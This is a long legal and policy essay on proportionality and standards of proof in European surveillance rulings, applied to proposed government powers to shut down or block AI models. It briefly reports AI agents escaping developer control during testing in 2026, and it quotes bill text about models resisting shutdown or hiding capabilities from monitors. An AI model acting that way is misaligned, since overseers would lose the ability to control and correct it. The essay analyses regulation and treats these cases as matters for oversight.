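| Necessity | Would something less intrusive do? | A comparison with the alternatives | Challengers suggest alternatives and the state explains why they fall short |
| Balance | Is the gain worth the harm to rights? | The size of both, and how sure anyone is of them | Both sides |

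The EU court took these steps roughly in order in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014). A 2006 directive required phone and internet companies to keep records of who contacted whom, when and from where, for between six months and two years. The records left out what people said or wrote, so the judges held that the directive did not destroy the core of the right to privacy. If it had, no benefit could have justified it. They readily accepted that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim.

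The judges also accepted suitability quickly. They called the records a valuable tool, after citing a 2002 conclusion by EU justice ministers. Opponents pointed out that criminals could use anonymous services, but the judges replied that this only made the directive less effective. Evidently, a measure can pass this step by helping a little. The American board that reviewed the NSA's phone records was much more demanding, since it looked for a case in which the records had changed an outcome.

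The directive failed the necessity test. It covered practically the whole European population, including people with no link to any crime and people bound by professional secrecy. It set no objective limit on which officials could see the records, and it did not require a court to approve requests first. It did not base the storage period on how useful the records were, and it let companies keep them outside the EU. The judges struck the directive down without asking how many crimes it had helped to solve.

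*Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework* (Mildebrath and González Vidal, 2026) reports that neither the EU Court of Justice nor the European Court of Human Rights has so far referred to quantitative evidence in data retention cases. The courts might not have got any if they had asked, since police forces questioned for a 2020 study could not provide reliable statistics. In *Škoberne v Slovenia* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights had "no doubt" that tracing communications could be very useful, but admitted that no empirical data demonstrated it. A first academic study, published in 2026 and covering 11 EU countries from 2000 to 2019, found that crime fell after countries introduced retention, starting at least a year later. This was apparently because people felt watched, not because police caught more offenders. Countries may have changed their policing in other ways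 at the same time, which could also explain the fall, but this is the type of evidence that the suitability step calls for.

### Judging abuse that has not happened

People under secret surveillance rarely know about it, so a court that required proof of surveillance would hear almost no cases. In *Klass And Others v Germany* (1978), several German lawyers challenged a law that let the authorities open mail and listen to phone calls. The European Court of Human Rights heard the case even though the lawyers could not show that anyone had listened to their calls. It asked whether the law contained "adequate and effective guarantees against abuse". It decided that the law did, partly because bodies independent of the surveillance agencies supervised the work, and ruled for Germany.

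Russia lost in *Case of Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015) even though Zakharov, the editor of a publishing house, had no proof that the security services had listened to his calls. Russian law made mobile phone companies install equipment that gave the services direct access to calls. The services needed a judge's permission to listen, but they did not have to show it to the company, so nobody outside could stop them from listening without it.

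The judges used the case to settle who can complain. If a secret surveillance law could apply to a person and the country offers no effective remedy, that person can complain simply because the law exists. If there is an effective remedy, the person must show a particular reason why they are at risk. Judge Dedov agreed with the result, but noted in his concurring opinion (Dedov, 2015) that there may be doubts about the court's competence to review a law in the abstract when no victim has been established. Those doubts have some force, because judges who read only the statute may condemn a power that officials use carefully.

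The court went further in *Case of Green Alliance v. Bulgaria* (2026), brought by an environmental association. Bulgaria's security agency can place officers inside private organisations, where they appear to be ordinary employees. Until 2018 the organisation had to agree. After the agency complained that some refused, the government removed this safeguard and widened the range of targets.

Bulgarian rules allowed a placement only for a "proven operational need", but a unit chief had to prove that need only to the head of the same agency. The judges found no time limit, no effective outside supervision and no remedy. They acknowledged there was no evidence of actual abuse, but rightly gave this little weight because the placements were secret.

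Under the ruling, Bulgaria can keep the power if it adds the missing guarantees. In all three cases the judges treated the fear of abuse as a reason to demand safeguards and did not try to estimate how likely abuse was. Their approach therefore can't show whether a power with good safeguards is still too dangerous to grant.

Other recent rulings against states follow the same pattern. In *Case of Szelényi and Others v. Hungary* (2026), the court condemned secret "integrity testing" that officials could order indiscriminately for state employees. In April it ruled against Bulgaria again, by five votes to two, because the security agency would not say whether it had gathered intelligence on the chair of a human rights group (The Sofia Globe's *European court*).

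But the court will accept some reuse of information collected for another purpose. In April 2025, in *Ships Waste Oil Collector v. the Netherlands*, it found no violation where Dutch prosecutors had passed phone calls intercepted in criminal investigations to the competition authority, which was pursuing companies for price-fixing. Dutch law provided for such transfers, and the companies could contest them in court afterwards. A legislator who fears that other departments will use an AI regulator's files should therefore ban the transfers in the statute rather than rely on judges to stop them.

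### Safeguards from start to finish

Bulk interception means collecting large volumes of messages and searching them later. The Strasbourg court accepted it in principle in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021). States have wide discretion over whether to adopt it but less over how they run it. They need "end-to-end safeguards": officials must assess necessity and proportionality at every stage, a body independent of the government must authorise the operation at the outset, and independent bodies must supervise it and later review it. The judges listed eight things that the law must define clearly. The right-hand column adapts them to a hypothetical law on monitoring AI chips.

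| What an interception law must define | A chip-monitoring equivalent |
|---|---|
| The grounds for authorising interception | Signs of an undeclared training run above a stated size |
| When officials may intercept a person's communications | When officials may examine one customer's use of a data centre |
| How authorisation works | Approval by a body the minister does not control |
| How officials select, examine and use material | Which readings analysts may search, and for what purpose |
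| Precautions before sharing material | A ban on passing readings to police or spy agencies without separate approval |
| Limits on duration and storage, and rules for deletion | An end date for each authorisation, and deletion after a year |
| Independent supervision, with power to correct breaches | Inspectors who can order officials to stop |
| Independent review afterwards | A tribunal open to any owner or customer who suspects misuse |

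Britain lost this case because of three practical failings that Parliament could fix: a minister authorised the interception, the applications did not describe the categories of search terms, and search terms linked to a particular person needed no prior approval.

The judges also said that a state may authorise interception on fairly wide grounds if other guarantees make up for it. Legislators should be careful about relying on this, because broad grounds were associated with more unlawful states of emergency, and supervision can weaken while the broad wording stays in force.

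In *National Security as Exception*, Duroy and Scheinin (2026) argue that the European Court of Human Rights has stopped asking whether mass surveillance is necessary or proportionate and checks only whether the procedures look right. They note that its judgments called bulk interception "valuable" without public evidence of how it had performed. They would make the state show a proven or well-founded benefit, measure the intrusion and compare the two. They also think the court trusts western European governments more than others, and contrast its deference to Britain and Sweden with its strictness towards Russia and Hungary.

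The first criticism is largely right. Anderson's review of the British powers left proportionality to Parliament, and the Strasbourg judges mostly left the question to the state, so politicians did the weighing that the proportionality test is supposed to check. The second criticism is harder to judge, because the Russian system gave the security services direct access to calls, and that alone is a good reason for strictness.

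Duroy and Scheinin also doubt that bulk interception can find unknown terrorists, because terrorists are so rare. Suppose one person in a million is plotting an attack. A filter that catches nearly every plotter but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag about 10,000 innocent people for each plotter. This argument is weaker against monitoring large training runs, because there are far fewer runs than people. The same error rate among 1,000 runs would produce about ten false alarms, which inspectors could check.

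### When a threat has to be real

The Court of Justice of the European Union has asked for more proof of the threat itself. In October 2020 it ruled on French, Belgian and British laws, in cases including *La Quadrature du Net*. *The Court of Justice confirms that EU law precludes national legislation* (2020), its summary of the rulings, explains that governments may not normally make companies keep everybody's traffic and location data, even for national security. They may do so when there are "sufficiently solid grounds" for claiming that they face a serious threat that is "genuine and present or foreseeable". The order must last no longer than strictly necessary, though a government can extend it if the threat persists. A court or independent body must be able to check that the threat exists, and its decision must bind the government.

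In practice, governments have found ways around these conditions. Mildebrath and González Vidal cite a legal scholar's complaint that France has affirmed such a threat continuously since 1994, turning an exception into the rule. France's highest courts accepted this. The Czech Supreme Court confirmed in January 2026, almost twelve years after *Digital Rights Ireland*, that the country's blanket retention law conflicts with EU law, upholding an April 2025 decision in a journalist's favour (EDRi's *Czech ministry apologizes to journalist for blanket collection of mobile phone data* (2026)). An analyst who relies on courts to stop an abuse early should allow for such delays when estimating M.

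The EU court may soon relax its position. In September 2026 one of its advocates general, who advise the judges, proposed allowing general retention for more purposes if companies keep different types of data in "genuinely watertight" separation, so that nobody can combine them into a picture of someone's life. *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026), the court's press release, adds that he still found the Belgian law in question disproportionate, partly because it let companies decide some of what to keep and for how long. His opinion does not bind the judges, who had yet to rule when he gave it.

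### Putting numbers on the balance

The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy, author of *A Theory of Constitutional Rights*, proposed a formula for the last step:

W = (I₁ × A₁ × R₁) ÷ (I₂ × A₂ × R₂)

Side 1 is safety and side 2 is liberty. For each side, I is how much is at stake in the particular case, A is the general importance of the principle, and R is the reliability of the evidence. Alexy scores the stakes as 1 (light), 2 (moderate) or 4 (serious), and reliability as 1 (certain), 1/2 (plausible) or 1/4 (not evidently false). Safety prevails if W is above 1, and liberty prevails if it is below 1.

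Suppose both principles have the same general importance, so that A₁ and A₂ cancel out. It is only plausible that an AI safety power would prevent a serious harm, so safety gets 4 × 1/2 = 2. The power would certainly cause a moderate loss of liberty, so liberty gets 2 × 1 = 2. W is then 1, which is a tie. For Alexy, a tie means the constitution permits either choice and the legislature may decide. A court would then uphold the power if the legislature had granted it, but the ruling would not show that granting it was wise.

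Better evidence can break the tie. W would rise to 2 if tests made the danger certain, and fall to 1/2 if they left it merely not evidently false. The formula discounts a poorly supported fear of abuse in the same way. Serious abuse predicted on plausible evidence also scores 4 × 1/2 = 2, the same as the moderate loss that is certain.

The reliability of an estimate is different from the probability it gives. For example, astronomers can be almost certain that an asteroid has a one in a million chance of hitting the Earth. Anyone who gives the stakes less weight because a catastrophe is unlikely, and then rates the estimate as less reliable for the same reason, counts the unlikelihood twice.

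The formula has limits when the harm is extinction. On the three-point scale, extinction scores 4, the same as any other serious harm. If the evidence is only "not evidently false", safety gets 4 × 1/4 = 1, and a certain but moderate restriction on companies outweighs it with 2. Alexy also described a finer scale with nine grades, from 1 to 256. There, extinction would get 256 × 1/4 = 64 and a restriction in the middle of the range would get 16, so safety would outweigh the restriction. The facts are the same in both calculations, so the choice of scale decides the result. The formula is useful for making judges state their assumptions, but they can't use it to determine how much worse extinction is than other disasters.

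### Applying the test to AI

The test would apply to the shutdown power proposed in Britain and to the European Commission's power to recall a model. Neither court has authority over the United States, where AI bills set their own standards for judges to apply.

An order to shut down a data centre interferes with property and trade, and European judges usually give governments wide discretion over economic regulation. The British government has objected that a kill switch would leave the same systems available abroad, which is an argument about suitability. Judges who followed *Digital Rights Ireland* would probably answer that a power with gaps can still be suitable. A power could therefore pass the legal test even if r, the share of the danger it removes, was tiny.

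Blocking a model may also restrict speech, especially when the order affects people it was not aimed at. In 2012 the Strasbourg court ruled against Turkey in a case brought by Ahmet Yıldırım, whose academic website became inaccessible when the authorities blocked all of Google Sites to stop access to one page. The American order of June 2026 had a similar side effect on Anthropic's American users. Users of a blocked AI model might argue that they had also lost access to information, though it is unclear how far judges would treat a model's answers like a website.

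Monitoring the people who use AI chips raises the privacy questions that these courts know best. Companies have some protection too, since the Green Alliance judgment confirms that an organisation's offices can count as its "home" and its messages as "correspondence". A scheme that reported only a chip's location would be fairly easy to defend, but one that recorded which customer ran what, and when, would collect data similar to the phone records in *Digital Rights Ireland*. A state might help its case by having one body store the chips' locations and another the customers' names, and by requiring a judge's order to combine them.

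Slow courts are a bigger problem for shutdowns than for monitoring. Green Alliance applied to the European Court of Human Rights in January 2022 and won in February 2026. A power to monitor chips would probably still be in use after four years, so a ruling could still change it. A company shut down for a month could at best get compensation by then, and would need a national court that could act within days to lift the shutdown in time.

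A state defending an AI safety power would also have to show that the threat was real, and the escapes of 2026 would be only part of the proof. But European judges do not always require proof of harm. In 2002 an EU court rejected Pfizer's challenge to a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed, although scientists disagreed about the danger to people. The court held that authorities could act before a risk was fully proven, but not on a purely hypothetical risk. A similar rule would suit AI better than one that made states wait for a catastrophe.

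The requirement that an emergency order be temporary is harder to apply. A danger from AI could remain "foreseeable" for as long as anyone trains advanced models, so a government could renew its powers as France has done. A legislature could reduce this risk by stating in advance what evidence would end the emergency, such as a test showing that the model can no longer copy itself to outside computers.

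The proportionality test normally applies to powers that a state has used or adopted, so it does more to prevent states from granting a dangerous power than from refusing a necessary one. But states also have duties to protect people. In 2024 the Strasbourg court found that Switzerland had violated the rights of a group of older women by doing too little about climate change. The judges could rely on decades of research reviewed by the UN's climate panel. No comparable body of research exists for AI catastrophe, and Mildebrath and González Vidal report that even a duty to adopt data retention would probably arise only in exceptional circumstances. A state whose parliament refused a shutdown power would therefore be unlikely to lose in Strasbourg, even if the refusal was a mistake.

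## Who should have to prove what, and how firmly?

European judges make a state justify the security powers it adopts, but they mostly leave parliaments free to refuse such powers. A parliament therefore has to decide for itself who must prove what, both when it votes on a power and when an official later wants to use it. The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence does not settle the question. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be before anyone should accept a claim. In a criminal trial, the prosecution has the burden, and the standard is proof beyond reasonable doubt. In most civil cases, the person suing has the burden but need only show that the claim is more likely true than false.

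Changing who has to prove the case can cancel out a change in how strong the proof must be. Suppose one law lets officials stop a model if they show at least a 10% chance that it is dangerous, while another stops every model unless its developer shows more than a 90% chance that it is safe. Once all the evidence is in, the two laws stop the same models. They differ when evidence is missing. An untested model stays on the market under the first law and comes off under the second.

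American law on medicines and dietary supplements shows how much the burden of proof matters. A drug company has to prove to the Food and Drug Administration that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it. For supplements, Congress decided in 1994 that the agency has to prove danger. The agency did not ban ephedra, a weight-loss ingredient linked to heart attacks and strokes, until 2004. A judge then ruled that the agency hadn't proved low doses dangerous, and an appeals court restored the ban in 2006.

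Lawyers separate the duty to produce evidence from the duty to persuade. AI developers can test their own models at any time, but outsiders usually can't. A sensible law would therefore make developers hand over test results and give evaluators access, even if the government still had to persuade a judge. If a company refused access, the judge could assume the missing tests would have gone badly.

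### What each mistake costs

The standard of proof should depend on how much damage each type of mistake does. The legal scholar John Kaplan applied this idea to trials in 1968, and it works the same way for an order to stop an AI model. Let p be the chance that the model is dangerous, F the cost of acting wrongly (stopping a harmless model) and N the cost of wrongly holding back (leaving a dangerous one running). Acting has an expected loss of (1 − p) × F from mistakes, and holding back has one of p × N. Acting is better when

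p × N > (1 − p) × F

which rearranges to

p > F ÷ (F + N)

If acting wrongly and wrongly failing to act are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, the usual civil standard. The eighteenth-century judge William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. If that means a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a jury should convict only when it is more than 91% sure. For a dangerous AI model, failing to act may be the worse mistake. If it is nine times as bad as issuing a needless order, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. Insisting on proof that a catastrophe is likely would then be a mistake, because by the time anyone had that proof, the expected harm from waiting would far exceed the harm from a needless order.

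Severe abuse raises the threshold again. Suppose N is 9 and an ordinary mistaken order does 1 unit of harm, mostly through lost business and interrupted work. But one mistaken order in ten is really an attempt to cripple a company the government dislikes, and does 81 units of harm. The average harm from acting wrongly, F, is then 9, and the threshold rises from 10% to 50%. F should also include damage beyond the company. MeriTalk reports that the Congressional Research Service thought the government's actions against Anthropic raised questions about competition, innovation and America's position in advanced AI.

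The formula is easy to misuse if an order doesn't fully work. N is the loss that acting would have avoided, minus the loss that acting causes. If a catastrophe would cause a loss of 10, and an order that causes a loss of 1 would certainly prevent it, N is 10 − 1 = 9. If the order would work only half the time, N is 5 − 1 = 4, and the threshold doubles from 10% to 20%.

A low threshold also produces many false alarms. When officials act on models that each have exactly a 10% chance of being dangerous, they will be wrong nine times out of ten. People who support a 10% threshold should be ready to defend that error rate. Frequent false alarms also help dishonest officials hide abuse, because an order meant to punish a company looks much like an honest mistake. A low threshold therefore increases the risk of abuse unless officials have to give reasons that an independent reviewer can check.

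Ordering a shutdown requires more specific evidence than creating the power to order one. In the earlier break-even example, the shutdown power was worth having if the chance of a catastrophe over ten years exceeded 2%. A legislator who accepts those numbers needs only enough evidence to believe that the risk from AI in general is that high, but an official who wants to stop a particular model needs evidence about that model.

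### Two bills and a leaked draft

Frazier complains that lawmakers who want AI kill switches have left it unclear when using one would be justified. Two bills before Congress and a draft that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers give three different answers.

| | Kill Switch bill | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must the government show? | A "covered incident" has happened | A catastrophic risk is present or impending | A catastrophic risk is foreseeable and imminent |
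| Who decides first? | The homeland security secretary | The commerce secretary | A federal court |
| Who has to start the court case? | The company | The company | The government |
| What happens to the model in the meantime? | The order applies | The order applies | It stays available unless a judge steps in |

The test in the Kill Switch bill is whether an incident has already happened, which is usually easier to prove than a forecast. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, describes a power over systems "that can cause catastrophic harm", but the bill's text requires neither a catastrophe nor the risk of one. An incident counts if a model's unintended conduct kills ten people or does $100 million of economic damage. It also counts if the model interferes with an instruction to shut down, or hides a capability, intention or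 action from a monitoring system, so a model that concealed one harmless shortcut would give the secretary a reason to act.

The secretary's response must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, so a judge could overturn a shutdown for something trivial. But the company would have to obey first, because violating an order could cost it up to $20 million a day. It would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and no reply within five days would count as a refusal. Lieu's text sets no expiry date for an order and no standard of proof. A court would probably apply the ordinary test of whether an agency's decision was arbitrary, which gives officials a good deal of discretion.

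The bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI could argue that this covers the Hugging Face breach, since its agents were being tested when they escaped. The better reading is probably that the exclusion stops applying once an agent leaves the test environment, because the bill defines red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment. Congress should settle this in the bill's text, since many of the known incidents began in tests.

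The FRONTIER Act's test is about the future, but "imminent" restricts the commerce secretary less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", so the risk has to be close even if the disaster is further off. A model that might help someone build a weapon in two years could plausibly pose a risk today. The risk must also be "foreseeable and material", but the definition gives no probability for either word.

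If the drafters added a probability, they would have to combine it carefully with a standard of proof. Suppose "material" meant at least 10%, and the secretary had to show that a material risk was more likely than not. Testers think there is a 60% chance that their results are valid, in which case the model has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, and otherwise it has none. The secretary could issue the order, although the overall chance of a catastrophe is only 9%. If the results had a 40% chance of being valid and implied a 30% risk, the secretary could not act, although the overall chance would be 12%. Applying the 10% threshold to the overall chance would avoid both errors.

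The bill requires outside verifiers to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each, but the finding needed for an emergency order does not mention benefits. Someone who sues a licensed verifier over a death or injury must meet a demanding standard, "clear and convincing evidence" of wilful misconduct. The section-by-section summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan gives the commerce secretary the burden of justifying an emergency order at a hearing, but names no standard of proof.

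### Persuading a judge first

Anthropic's draft would make orders much harder to obtain. The government could block a model only if it threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to do more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would have to petition a federal court (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). It would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, users and the public.

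Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objected that the draft has no instruction for the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. In the formula, the judge would be told to estimate F but not N. The draft accounts for N only through a minimum, since the government must prove a risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries before the judge weighs anything. A risk of 60 injuries and a risk of 60 million deaths would both meet that minimum, and under the instruction that Hashim quotes, the judge would not have to treat them differently.

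Judges might consider the other side anyway, because American courts traditionally weigh the harm to both parties and the public interest before granting an injunction. But in a 2008 case about naval sonar and whales, the Supreme Court held that anyone seeking a preliminary injunction must show that irreparable harm is likely, not merely possible. If judges applied the same rule to AI, a 10% chance of catastrophe wouldn't be enough, however many people might die. Congress could prevent this by telling courts to weigh the harm of not blocking too, and by saying that a less than even chance of catastrophe can be enough.

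The case for strict proof rests on the executive's record. A government that has already blacklisted a company and cut off its models is more likely to bring a weak case against it, and a wrongful order from that government does more damage. Hashim sees the draft as self-protection by a company that "a capricious executive branch" has targeted. That may well be right, but the company can still have a good argument. Rozenshtein called the June export letter "standardless" and noted that days earlier Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a blocking power with protection against political favouritism.

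Amodei's essay wanted the government to act "in light of third-party assessment", but the leaked draft tells courts not to defer to the assessors. Independent evaluators could be the best protection against a vindictive department, because a judge could ask why the department wanted to block a model that the evaluators had found safe. Judges should be free to reject an evaluator's conclusion, but a judge who has no technical training and gives that conclusion no special weight is left comparing the claims of two interested parties.

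Distrust of the executive is a better reason for having an independent judge decide than for demanding near-certainty of disaster. A court can refuse to defer to officials and still apply a 10% threshold. Officials would then find it difficult to block a model on a pretext but could still block one on an honest suspicion. Courts can also act quickly. American judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours, and a statute could require a judge to be on call for AI emergencies.

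After the draft leaked, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part that overrides state laws and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints. The company told Bloomberg that the bill represents the framework it had been advocating (*Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers*, 2026), but its earlier public proposal didn't require the risk to be imminent.

### Waiting for evidence

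All these rules depend on evidence being available when somebody needs it. The first *International AI Safety Report*, which about 100 experts wrote in 2025 under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, called this problem an "evidence dilemma". If governments act early, on limited evidence, they may adopt measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for stronger evidence, they may be unprepared when a danger appears, because AI abilities can improve quickly.

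Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, also in 2025, that demanding strong evidence is not neutral, because harms that have happened before are easier to study than unprecedented ones and AI companies control much of the information about their own systems. They compared calls for more evidence about AI to how tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s stressed scientific uncertainty to delay regulation. They wanted governments to begin with rules that produce evidence, and listed 15 goals for such rules.

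The tobacco comparison supports making companies disclose what they know, since tobacco companies hid their own damaging research. It lends less support to a power to shut down AI models. By 1964 the US surgeon general could cite many studies linking smoking to lung cancer, so the companies were resisting evidence that already existed. Nobody has comparable evidence of mass deaths from AI. But the escapes of 2026 showed that agents can get out of a developer's control, which was largely speculation when Casper and colleagues wrote.

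Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, writing in Science in 2025, were more favourable to evidence-based policy. But they too wanted policy to generate evidence, through testing before release, more openness about companies' safety practices, monitoring of harm after release and legal protection for outside researchers. So the two groups agreed on much of what governments should do first. The harder disagreement is about what a government may do, before the evidence arrives, to a model that looks dangerous.

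Calls for evidence can also delay safeguards against abuse. Officials often say that critics have no proof of misuse, when the officials hold the records that would show it. A legislature that makes AI companies disclose incidents should also make the government disclose its orders, refusals and errors, since each holds the records outsiders need to judge it.

### More proof for heavier orders

One response to the dilemma is to require little proof for mild measures and more for severe ones. These loss figures are invented, but the thresholds follow from the formula.

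| Measure | Cost of acting wrongly (F) | Cost of wrongly holding back (N) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require an incident report | 0.01 | 1 | 1% |
| Test a model before release | 0.1 | 2 | 5% |
| Stop a model for three days | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Stop it for three months | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| Withdraw it permanently | 27 | 9 | 75% |

Reports and tests have a lower N because missing one doesn't directly cause a disaster, but only makes a danger harder to notice. A legislature can also apply these duties to every developer above a certain size, so that officials never have to prove anything about a particular company. This leaves less room for favouritism because officials can't choose whom to test.

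A brief order is useful mainly because it gives officials time to find out whether a longer one is justified. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and officials order it stopped for three days while they test it. The test detects 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous rises to 50%, which is the threshold for a three-month order. If it passes, the chance falls to about 1% and the order should end. About 82% of such orders would end after three days. Without a test, the chance would still be 10% on the fourth day, and the order should lapse.

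The FRONTIER Act already has part of this structure. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning facts that support "a reasonable belief" that it happened. A final order needs a written finding, not just a preliminary determination. It lasts 90 days and can continue only if the commerce secretary makes a new finding on the current facts. The secretary can't impose a second provisional order on similar activity without materially different facts, which prevents an official from renewing a brief order indefinitely without having to prove anything.

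The provisional stage is still too long for such a low standard of proof. If a developer asked for a hearing on the first day and the department took the full 30 days to decide, the order could run for another week, or 38 days in all. A developer that waited until the tenth day to ask could be shut down for the full 45 days. A three-day order that only a judge could extend would fit the low standard much better.

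Some dangers might take longer than three days to test for. A judge could allow more time if officials showed that they had begun the necessary tests and could not have finished them in time, or if the developer had withheld access. This exception would need a firm limit, since an agency could otherwise extend an order by testing slowly. But a limit could let an order lapse while a dangerous model was still under suspicion, and no rule of proof can prevent both that and unjustified extensions.

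How intrusive a measure looks isn't always a good guide to F. Chip monitoring seems milder than a shutdown, but its misuse would be harder to notice. Chip monitoring should therefore need stronger proof than ordinary incident reporting, even though both only collect information.

### What objectors should have to show

If critics want a legislature to refuse a power, it can ask them to support their case too. It would be reasonable to expect them to explain which official could misuse which clause, what the official would gain, and why the safeguards would fail. A critic of the FRONTIER Act could say, for example, that a commerce secretary might time a provisional order to spoil a disfavoured company's product launch, then withdraw it before any court could review it. Legislators could check this claim against the Act's text and fix any flaw it reveals, but they can do much less with the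 claim that governments always abuse their powers.

Critics should have to produce an argument, but they shouldn't have to prove that abuse is likely. Someone outside government can't show how a future official will behave, and the relevant facts may be secret. Before 2013, few critics of the Patriot Act could have described how the NSA collected Americans' phone records under it, because the government and the surveillance court had interpreted the law in secret. If critics had been strictly required to name the mechanism, their fear would have been dismissed even though it turned out to be right. They should therefore also be able to cite how often officials have misused similar powers, even if they can't say how the new power would be misused.

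Advocates should give the same kind of account. Someone who wants a shutdown power should say which sort of system might cause a catastrophe, how officials would find out in time, and how an order would stop it. Legislators can then compare two similarly detailed explanations, rather than a vivid disaster on one side and a vague worry on the other.

### When the evidence is secret

The June order shows how secrecy can prevent outsiders from checking whether any standard of proof has been met. Duncan (2026) reported in The Washington Post that the government gave no official explanation at the time. According to S&P Global, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that the order followed the government's own evaluation of the risks and was not "based on a phone call". Asked whether Kessler's bureau had done the analysis, Kessler pointed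 to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Without access to the evaluation, nobody outside the government could judge its quality.

Evidence that nobody can challenge deserves less weight. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model has a 2% chance of being dangerous before any testing. If it is dangerous, officials have a 90% chance of reporting an alarming result. If it is harmless, officials working in secret still have a 30% chance of reporting one, because nobody corrects their mistakes. An alarming report then raises the chance of danger to about 6%, which is below the 10% threshold for a three-day order. If letting the developer's experts examine the test cuts that 30% to 5%, a report that survives their review raises the chance of danger to about 27%. Officials who want to act on limited evidence therefore have a good reason to share it.

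Evidence about an AI model often doesn't need to be kept secret from its developer, because much of it concerns a product the developer already has. A method for bypassing a model's safeguards may be too dangerous to publish, but the developer needs to see it to fix the flaw, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. A court could keep such details from the public and still let both sides argue about them.

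Intelligence from spies or intercepted messages is harder to share. If an informant reports that a terrorist group plans to use a certain model, showing the report to the company might expose the informant. In Britain, security-cleared lawyers called special advocates can challenge secret evidence for someone who isn't allowed to see it, though they usually can't discuss it with that person once they have read it. In the United States, the president cited national security when he ordered a Chinese-owned company, Ralls, to give up wind farm projects near a Navy site. In 2014 the federal appeals court in Washington held that Ralls should still have had access to the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it.

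An AI law could combine these protections by giving the developer all the unclassified evidence and a summary of the rest, and by letting a lawyer and a technical expert with security clearances examine the classified evidence on the developer's behalf. The FRONTIER Act lets the commerce secretary send Congress a classified annex with an order, which helps lawmakers supervise but doesn't give the company a way to answer. In a real emergency, a judge could reasonably approve a three-day stop after hearing only the government's secret evidence, but shouldn't approve a three-month order until someone on the developer's side has had a chance to test that evidence.
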